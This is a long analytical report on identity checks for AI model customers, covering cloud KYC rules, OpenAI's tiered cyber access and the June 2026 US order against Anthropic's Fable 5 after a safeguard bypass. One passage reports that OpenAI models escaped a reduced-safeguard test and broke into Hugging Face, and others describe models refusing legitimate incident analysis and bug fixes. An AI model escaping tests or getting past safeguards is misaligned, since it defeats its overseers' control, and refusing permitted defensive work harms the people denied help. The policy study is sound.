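| Anyone, with no check | 999,000 | 1,000 | $49,950 |
| Verified | 899,100 | 50 | $899,100 |
| Not verified | 99,900 | 950 | $5,258 |

The provider can help verified users with much riskier work than before and be far stricter with unverified users. The limit for verified users rises 18-fold because honest users are 18 times as likely as attackers to pass the check. If attackers passed as often as honest users, perhaps by forging, borrowing or buying identities, the limits would all be equal and the check would achieve nothing. Even a good check leaves some honest people with less help than before, because those behind the 99,900 requests could not or would not pass it.

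Checking customers' identities should also deter some people whom no filter would catch. An anonymous customer who misuses a model loses only an account and an email address, while one who has shown a passport can be banned by name and is easier for the police to trace. That threat only deters people within reach of the law, so it would do little to stop a foreign intelligence officer.

### From banks to cloud hosts

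Banks check their customers to keep out money launderers, fraudsters and people who fund terrorism. Wood, of the trade-software company Descartes, divides the work into three parts. The bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It examines what the customer does and where the money comes from. It also assesses the risk that the customer is involved in financial crime. Only the first part is an identity check, and the second is similar to account-level monitoring, so a provider that copied the banks in full would do both.

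In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending the practice to companies that rent out compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, they argue that the US government should do four things:

1. Set a threshold of computing power, and adjust it over time, so that the scheme catches developers of the most advanced models and leaves others alone.
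2. Tell providers which records to keep and which high-risk clients to report.
3. Build the capacity to design the scheme with the industry and enforce it.
4. Persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

They think customer checks have an advantage over restricting chip sales. A government can stop a chip from leaving the country but has little control over it once it has left. A cloud company can limit how much computing a client uses and suspend the client at any time.

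Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with developers of powerful models, who stand out by how much computing they buy. An intruder who asks a finished model for help may use no more computing than an office worker. A company that sells access to models therefore can't use a computing threshold to decide whom to check.

#### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud hosts to check their customers' identities. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) covers US companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice, and it applies to free trials as well.

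A host would first have to work out whether a customer is a "US person", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country. It would have to do the same for anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. If all of them are US persons, the rest of the rule wouldn't apply. Otherwise the host would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the network addresses from which the customer manages the account.

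The host must also verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents or some other method. It must have written procedures for cases where it can't form a reasonable belief about who the customer is, covering when it will turn the customer away and when it will allow restricted use under closer watch. It must keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. It must make its foreign resellers run the same checks.

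Alrwais and colleagues rented servers with a false name, a false address and a working phone number. This rule would have made a host get better evidence than that from a foreign applicant, but an applicant who passed as an American would have avoided most of its requirements.

The proposal would also require hosts to report transactions that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with the potential to aid cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). Hosts would have to report what they have reason to believe as well as what they know, and violations could bring civil or criminal penalties. The law firm also noted a worry that US hosts would lose business, because America's allies had announced no similar requirements.

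The proposal would cover a foreign customer who rents a server to run an open-weight model, but it doesn't seem to cover someone who sends requests to Claude or GPT, because that person doesn't run their own software on the provider's machines. The proposal was still not final in March 2025, almost a year after public comment closed, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since.

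#### Later rules and bills

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties have since entered US law through export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing sales of some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users that are based in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose parent companies are. The rule leaves the day-to-day checking to the buyer, which may have the least interest in doing it well.

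The Remote Access Security Act would come closer to AI models. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can still rent time on them, and the bill would let BIS require licences for this. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House passed it in January by 369 votes to 22.

The bill's reach depends on which version becomes law. The House version covers a foreign person's use, over any network, of anything subject to export controls, if the Commerce Secretary finds that this could pose a serious security risk. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the US think tank IAPS, that wording appears to include software services and could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. The Senate version covers only rented infrastructure, and only users connected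 with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed services on which customers train or run models.

The bill was still pending at the end of June. If it passes, BIS will have to write rules on which items and users need a licence. A provider that has to refuse Russian users must find out which of its users are Russian, so a licensing power over models would lead to identity checks even if the bill doesn't mention them.

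### The providers' own checks

AI companies have gone further than any of these rules require. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced organisation verification, which asks someone at a business to show a government-issued ID before the business can use certain advanced models. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which has since become part of a suite called Daybreak. OpenAI now sorts customers who do security work into three groups.

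| Tier | Who can have it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing; the ordinary safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses; a few individuals by exception | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model |

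Blue is for work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Red is for authorised attacks on a company's own defences and for research into new flaws. Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model. Blue users get the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. A self-employed researcher who passes every check open to individuals therefore still gets less help from OpenAI's best general model than a large company's security team can get.

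An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on a stricter form of account security before starting the identity check. OpenAI reviews the application and may ask what defensive work the applicant plans to do. After approval, the user must still switch Daybreak on for a request before any restrictions loosen. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI tells people who fail the identity check that its support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it.

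Since 1 October 2026 individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that its owner is present. OpenAI rejects the equivalent credentials stored on a phone or in a password manager because it wants a credential that nobody can copy. This matters more for verified accounts because a thief who takes one over gets the trust its owner earned, as well as the access any stranger could have. A physical key stops someone who has only a password, but it may not stop malware that takes over a session after the owner has signed in.

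A company that uses GPT-6 Cyber through the API must send its requests from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen API key alone should be useless from any other address. Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, and may not resell it, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product. A company whose product runs on OpenAI's models must set up a separate project for its security staff, which keeps the product's thousands of unknown users away from the looser safeguards.

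These checks establish who someone is and, to some extent, what they do for a living, but not whether they have permission to test a particular system. A verified tester who attacks a company without a contract could get the same help as one with a contract, at least until they are detected some other way. OpenAI deals with this partly by making approved users agree not to exceed their authority, and partly by keeping some safeguards even for Red customers. If a tester misused this access, OpenAI would also know whom to pursue, unlike the provider in the earlier example.

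Verification can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individuals and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee that they would regain it.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which approved Helton's application. The company also asks some customers to prove their identity when their accounts show signs of abuse. Most users never face this check, but it happens only after something has looked wrong, whereas OpenAI checks customers before it loosens any restrictions.

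In June 2026 Anthropic began to distinguish more sharply between known and unknown customers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Anthropic therefore knew who was using the more dangerous version but knew much less about who was using Fable 5. A government order issued within three days of the release depended on that difference.

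### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning.

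Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not comply, and the order arrived at 5.21 p.m.

NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a German visitor in Boston and some of Anthropic's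 own engineers.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including Americans.

#### Who lost access, and why

Honest users lost access because of two decisions. The government chose to cover all foreigners, and Anthropic, unable to tell foreigners from Americans, stopped serving both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 million people used Fable 5, including 25 million Americans and 1,000 foreigners working for a hostile intelligence service. An order that covered only those 1,000, applied perfectly, would have cut off no honest users. The actual order would have cut off 74,999,000 honest foreigners, and the missing nationality checks would have added 25 million Americans. Even if Anthropic had known exactly who its customers were, it could have kept serving only the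 Americans, about a quarter of the honest users cut off, because the order covered all foreigners.

Even that quarter would have been hard to save. A network address shows roughly where a person is and a payment card shows which bank they use, but neither shows citizenship. Many of Anthropic's customers are also companies whose staff, contractors and customers use the model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the problem extends to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model without anyone logging in to Claude. To obey the order selectively, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone behind each API key, which it could not have learned by checking the account holder's passport.

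The way the government relaxed the order is a better argument for identity checks. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, and his letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the exemption included those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The government was willing to trust the organisations, so nobody had to check each employee's nationality.

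Fable 5 came back on 1 July, a few days after the version with fewer safeguards, whose users Anthropic and the government could name. Although they were known, these vetted partners had lost access on 12 June along with everyone else and waited two weeks to get it back. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part and called the arrangement a short-term step.

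#### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order, but officials gave several. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic itself had said Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands because it was so good at finding software flaws. If only Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the public, a way past them was a serious matter.

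Officials also said Anthropic had left them no choice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the bypass a minor risk and refused to fix it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

Another possible reason for the order concerned Mythos, the restricted model. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to it. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the order. Anthropic offered Mythos only to companies it had selected, so if the suspicion was right, the failure was in the controls that depended on knowing the customer.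 How the group might have got in is unknown.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own view of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was necessary.

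#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before release, and none had found a method that unlocked the model's abilities broadly. Anthropic warned that if recalling models over narrow bypasses became the general standard, new releases would stop across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

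Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sorts of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

Anthropic has the better case on the evidence of the bypass itself, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic also says that government testers examined the safeguards from before and after the episode and found both extremely strong. The government's case depends on what a slightly different technique might have released, which officials could not know that Friday afternoon. A pause of a few days to find out would have been easier to defend than a ban of more than two weeks on every foreigner.

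The order restricted who could use the models, but nationality checks did not end the dispute. Anthropic's new classifier changed what Fable 5 would answer, which helped to get the order lifted. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and agreed to report serious bypasses quickly. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

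### Whether the law reaches model access

The government's power to issue the order is doubtful. Export law covers the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends Fable 5 a question sees only an answer, never the model's code or numerical weights. BIS had itself treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and three of its advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, supported that reading.

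The government could reply that a model's answers can leak the technology through distillation. The essay counters that export rules let companies give foreigners inside the country a program's compiled code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to control remote use. The order also cited a provision on military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to citizens of every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

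The legal doubts may matter less to companies than the precedent. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. President Trump set up that process by executive order on 2 June, and it lets officials and developers choose "trusted partners" for early access. A provider that can identify its customers could at least ask for an exemption like the one Mythos 5's users received. Otherwise, it may have to shut everybody out again.

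Companies that buy access now bear part of the burden. Greenberg Traurig advises them to identify which of their foreign employees and contractors can reach a restricted model, directly or through other software, and to be ready to cut those people off or send their requests to a different model.

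## The case for open access and defence at the target

The June order cut off security teams that were using Anthropic's models to find flaws in their own software. More than 100 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who had read Amazon's report, argues that a flaw still exists even if a model's safeguards make it harder to find. She thinks refusals mostly slow defenders down while attackers carry on, so she wants defenders to have the best models to find the flaws attackers find and fix them faster.

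Moussouris asks for defenders to have access, but somebody would still have to decide who is a defender. Other critics object to the checks themselves. Many of their arguments come from comments that hosting companies, civil-liberties groups and think tanks filed in 2024 on the Commerce Department's proposal for cloud hosts. Critics of the AI companies' own checks have since repeated several of these arguments.

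### Many checks, few attackers

i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) makes one of the fullest cases against the proposed customer checks. The coalition is a trade group for hosts, data centres and sellers of web addresses, and it was speaking for the companies that would have had to pay. The proposal was aimed at foreign customers, but a host cannot know which customers are foreign until it has checked them all. The department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey in which global banks put the cost of a review at $500 to $4,500, and one of its members thought a small company would need a year of engineering and upwards of $1 million to set up a system. The banks' figures are probably too high for a basic identity check, because banks also look into a customer's owners and money.

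Even the department's figure of $39 per customer adds up. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 1,000 of them attackers, and its checks stop half the attackers. The checks cost $39 million, or $78,000 for every attacker stopped. That is worth paying if those stopped would each have done $200,000 of damage, but they are probably the attackers who prepared least. If each of them would have done only $10,000 of damage, and each attacker who passes does $1 million, the provider has spent $39 million to prevent $5 million of damage, while the attackers who passed do $500 million.

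Several critics expected this pattern. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, predicted that attackers would use Americans as fronts or invent American customers with American network addresses, and that the rule would be a "mere inconvenience" to skilled state groups. The i2Coalition also quoted a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security. That committee concluded in 2023 that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American hosts, and warned that the trade in false identities would grow to meet attackers' demand. However, nobody had briefed the committee on any rigorous study of the trade-offs, so its conclusion rested on judgement.

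The argument is weaker when the attackers are amateurs. If a model can make an unprepared person dangerous, stopping unprepared people matters more than it used to, and two of the people behind the Changsha operation were undergraduates.

*Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026), a personal newsletter, applies the objection to a September 2026 attack on South Korean banks, in which someone used Claude Code and a free Chinese hacking tool. By Avis's account, the security company CrowdStrike traced the suspect through folders left open on the internet, and an identity register would have done no better. An identity check might still have kept the attacker away from Claude, though not from the free tool.

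The 2024 proposal let a host apply to skip identity checks if it ran an approved programme for detecting and responding to abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to make that the normal route, ideally with several hosts running a programme together. Such a programme is close to account-level monitoring. For a company that rents out servers, it may mean watching payments and network traffic, but for an AI provider it usually means software reading conversations. Critics who prefer this alternative would spare honest users the identity checks but subject them to monitoring, which is also intrusive.

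### People who cannot pass

In *When No ID Means No Internet*, an article on age checks for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, York and Lalwani (2026) ask what happens to people who can't prove their age. The same question applies to AI services. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have a physical government photo ID ready, and a phone or computer with a camera. A refugee who left home without papers can't do that. The i2Coalition thought the proposed rule would especially harm people living under repressive governments, who often depend on services that don't require their names.

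Independent researchers who pass an identity check may still gain little. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports a test of advanced security requests, such as getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to approved businesses through its Red tier, completed 95.0 per cent of them. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent, and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, the tier open to individuals who pass OpenAI's identity check. Blue access may help much more with milder work such as malware analysis.

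Some people lose access because of their nationality. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the effects in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The June order showed America's allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight. A group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model, and Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East have their own projects. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Hurel thinks further restrictions will push more countries towards Chinese models. American providers can no longer monitor users who make that switch.

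### Stores of identity papers

A company that checks identity documents, or its contractor, may end up holding copies. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic may ask for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. An outside company, Persona, runs the check. If the facial data were stolen, the user could not change it as they could a password.

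Kolas (2026) argues in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that each company that handles identity documents gives thieves another place to steal them. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. The breach was at a contractor that handled Discord's customer support.

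An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the company's new identity verification policy covers a small subset of users whose accounts have been flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. For those users, showing a passport may be better than losing the account. But according to Anthropic's help page, users may also have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks, so more users could be asked to do so.

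Governments, as well as thieves, may want this data. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that hosts with large stores of customer data would probably receive government orders to hand it over. The group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression, also objected to the proposed duty to tell the Commerce Department about foreigners training large AI models. It said this conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which stops such companies from giving customers' details to the government without legal process. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) raised the same conflict, though it generally supported the proposal's goal.

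### A few companies at the gate

In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of the attackers' commands and code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. It processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and the analysis sent none of the stolen passwords in the logs outside the company.

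OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* draws a lesson about control. Hugging Face owned the evidence and the systems under attack, but needed its model providers' permission to study them with the tools it had chosen. Verification might have got it that permission, but a victim that has not already applied has to wait for approval during the intrusion.

Hurel uses the term fragmentation for the spread of separate rules, with each company setting its own tiers. She asks who chooses the criteria, whether anyone publishes them and what a rejected applicant can do. She also warns of capture, in which governments shape what companies sell by bargaining with each one separately. A company that wants public contracts, or has recently angered officials, has little power to refuse. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*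 that Anthropic now has three tiers of verified access, and Avis notes that the company reviews the highest tier with the US government.

But Hurel sees reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more capable versions. She wants companies and governments to agree on shared, published rules, which would answer the complaint about arbitrary gatekeepers without giving everyone access.

### Models that anyone can download

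Hugging Face could get round the safeguards because a capable open-weight model was available, and an attacker can do the same. This argument depends on how far open models trail closed ones, which is usually estimated at some months. Hurel notes that the evidence for this estimate is disputed, but says that some open models are close to the best closed ones on cybersecurity tests. Closed models are still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw.

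Security specialists made the same point about Fable 5. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter's signatories said that Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce what Amazon had found. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a month later David Sacks said a newer Kimi model had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. These are claims by opponents of the restrictions, not measurements of the gap between the models. Some specialists disagreed with the letter, and one accused signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

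Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months. If closed models learned to do something a year ago, attackers can already download a model that does it, and a refusal mostly inconveniences honest users. If closed models learned it last month, a refusal keeps it from most attackers for about five more months. In the formula, d, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, starts low for a new ability and rises towards 1 as open models catch up. Open models are therefore a good reason to lift restrictions over time, but a poor reason never to impose them. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses, so some defenders need the new model before everyone else gets it.

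Kolas reports that the intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped a test in which OpenAI had turned the safeguards down. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved when it published its account. The break-in therefore does not prove that attackers use open models, and neither a ban on open models nor an identity check on customers would have stopped it. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

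### Protecting the target

Supporters of open access would focus on making attacks fail, starting with faster repairs. More than 200 companies have signed a letter, published in August, on better defence against AI-assisted attacks. According to *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), the letter endorses measuring how much of its systems a company covers, how fast it contains an intrusion and whether its fixes work. The letter sets no binding targets.

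Finding more flaws does not guarantee more repairs. Companies rely on a lot of open-source software, which is often maintained by small teams or volunteers. *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026) reports that AI-generated security reports have overwhelmed some maintainers so badly that they have stopped accepting them. OpenAI's head of Daybreak wants researchers to send better findings and coordinate more. The US government has set up a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the work. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the programme's promises overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. This is a problem for Moussouris's argument because, if repair is the bottleneck, wider access to flaw-finding models helps attackers immediately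 but helps defenders only when somebody has time to write the patch.

Other defences do not depend on software makers. After SesameOp, the backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI, Microsoft advised companies to limit unauthorised access to outside services with their firewalls and proxies, the gateways that relay web traffic. A company can set these limits separately for each machine. In the earlier example, blocking OpenAI for everyone cost $30,000 a day to avoid $400 of expected harm. Suppose half that harm comes through servers, which rarely need a chatbot, and an administrator paid $60 an hour spends half an hour a day keeping a list of exceptions. Blocking OpenAI only on the servers then costs $30 a day to avoid up to $200 of expected harm. The block is worthwhile unless more than 85 per cent of that harm moves elsewhere, such as to an employee's laptop.

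Companies can also monitor how the services they allow are used. Microsoft published a search that lists every program that has contacted OpenAI's API, with the number of connections, machines and days. If it found a coding assistant on 60 programmers' laptops and a maintenance tool on one server that had contacted OpenAI every day for four months, the server would deserve a closer look. The intruders would have been harder to spot on a programmer's laptop, because they had hidden their programs inside Microsoft's own tools for software developers. Microsoft therefore also recommends security software that can block malicious files even when the company's antivirus has missed them.

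Guarding API keys protects other people as well as the company that owns them. Developers can keep keys out of their code, scan packages for keys before publication, give each project a separate key with a spending limit, and restrict each key to known network addresses. A scan before publication would have found some of the keys that the French-speaking activist collected. After its break-in, Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected keys and passwords, then did the same more widely as a precaution.

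These defences work best for organisations with security staff. A small charity may have nobody to read its firewall logs, but a service's request filters or account bans protect it without any effort. Some victims also have no network to defend. A firewall could not have protected the people who paid to chat with invented partners on the Chinese studio's dating apps, but Anthropic could stop Claude's part in the fraud by closing the studio's accounts.

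### Proving a fact without giving a name

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows a website that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. The proposal was mainly meant to address AI-run fake accounts, but a model provider could use the credential to keep some of the benefits of identity checks without learning who its customers are.

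They set two requirements. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then use it under a different pseudonym on each service, and neither the issuer nor the services can connect those pseudonyms, even if they share their records. One way of building this has three steps.

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has no credential yet, then signs a secret number that stays on the applicant's phone. The issuer never sees the number itself.
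2. When the person joins a service, the phone combines the secret with the service's name to produce a pseudonym. The calculation gives the same result every time for that service and an unrelated one for any other, and nobody can work backwards from it to the secret.
3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true which reveals nothing more. Here the statement is that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer has signed.

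This would help most against account pools. If every account had required a credential, Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts would have needed the credentials of nearly 5,000 people. At $50 each, the use of 5,000 credentials would cost $250,000. After a ban, the same credentials would produce the same pseudonyms, so a second pool would cost another $250,000. Free trials would be harder to exploit for the same reason. Honest customers would show a passport only to the issuer, if they had to show one at all, so Anthropic would have no copy to lose.

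A credential of this kind doesn't stop an attacker who uses a single account, because the thief with the stolen code is a real person, and so is a spy. It doesn't stop someone using a stolen API key either, because the key's owner has already passed the check. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and proxy resellers would have good reason to buy them. The credential also lacks the deterrent effect of a passport check, because nobody can trace the holder. A provider could ban a pseudonym but couldn't identify the person using it.

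A similar credential could prove something other than personhood. The European Union has built an age-checking app that shows platforms only that a user is old enough. A citizenship credential might have let Anthropic keep serving some Americans in June without learning their names, though it would not have worked for people using a company's shared API key. A credential showing a professional security qualification would help the hired tester more than proof of being human, but it would not show that the tester had permission to attack a particular system. The system's owner would have to issue a separate credential for that job.

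Somebody still has to check people at the start. Kolas points out that users set up the European app with a government ID or something similar, so the store of identity documents moves to an earlier step instead of disappearing. A refugee without papers may fail that check too. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues recommend several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out, but someone who qualifies with five issuers could then hold five credentials. A provider would also have to decide which governments to trust, because a state that issues credentials could give its own hackers as many as they needed.

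## Can a provider tell attackers from legitimate customers?

A personhood credential could stop one person from opening 5,000 accounts, but the provider would still have to work out which customers are attackers. Attackers make up a tiny share of customers, so even if a detector rarely flags legitimate accounts, most of the accounts it flags can still be legitimate.

### Few attackers among many customers

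Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts and attackers hold 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 950 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers, so only about 9 per cent of its flags are right. If the provider banned accounts on these flags alone, V would be about $910 a day for each banned account, compared with $100 in the earlier example, where the provider was 90 per cent sure that the account belonged to an attacker.

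Catching every attacker would barely raise the share of correct flags, which would still be about 9 per cent. Reducing false flags helps much more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of honest accounts, the share would be about 49 per cent.

The provider could also look for a second signal. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of attackers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers. If the provider used this signal alone, fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. The signal becomes valuable when the provider acts only on accounts that trigger both signals, provided the two are independent.

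| Detector | Attackers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal, wrong about 0.1% of honest accounts | 950 | 10,000 | 9% |
| First signal, wrong about 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| First signal (0.1%) and an independent second signal | 760 | 100 | 88% |
| First signal (0.1%) and an overlapping second signal | 760 | 5,000 | 13% |

The 88 per cent can be calculated using odds. Before any evidence, the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 9,999. The first signal is 950 times as common among attackers as among honest customers (95 ÷ 0.1), and the second is 80 times as common (80 ÷ 1). Multiplying the starting odds by 950 and then by 80 gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88 per cent.

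The provider can multiply the two signals' false-positive rates only if an honest customer who triggers the first signal is no more likely than other honest customers to trigger the second. That fails if both signals come from the same behaviour. A hired tester who asks how to exploit a flaw will probably also ask about stolen passwords, so a filter for each topic would flag the same honest people. The last row of the table assumes that half the honest customers who trigger the first signal also trigger the second. A better second signal would come from a different source, such as a cardholder's report that the payment card was stolen. Microsoft's tip about the SesameOp backdoor was this kind of evidence, because it came from the victim's network and was independent of OpenAI's own monitoring.

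### What 832 banned accounts can show

To combine signals properly, a provider has to know how common each one is among attackers and among honest customers. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts provides frequencies only for attackers. The researchers selected these accounts from the many more that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year, keeping those with enough detail to match against ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques. They summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summary, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. These covered all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, from scouting a target to damaging it.

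They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Security specialists usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues added the parts so that a worrying case would still register when one was absent or unknown. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and someone who has built working malware scores 0.9 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution, and 0 for damage because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 60 out of 100.

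One of their own examples is a novice who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding tool. The novice has no harmful intent but would still get a substantial score. That makes sense if investigators use the score to choose which accounts to look at first, but it would be a poor reason to ban someone.

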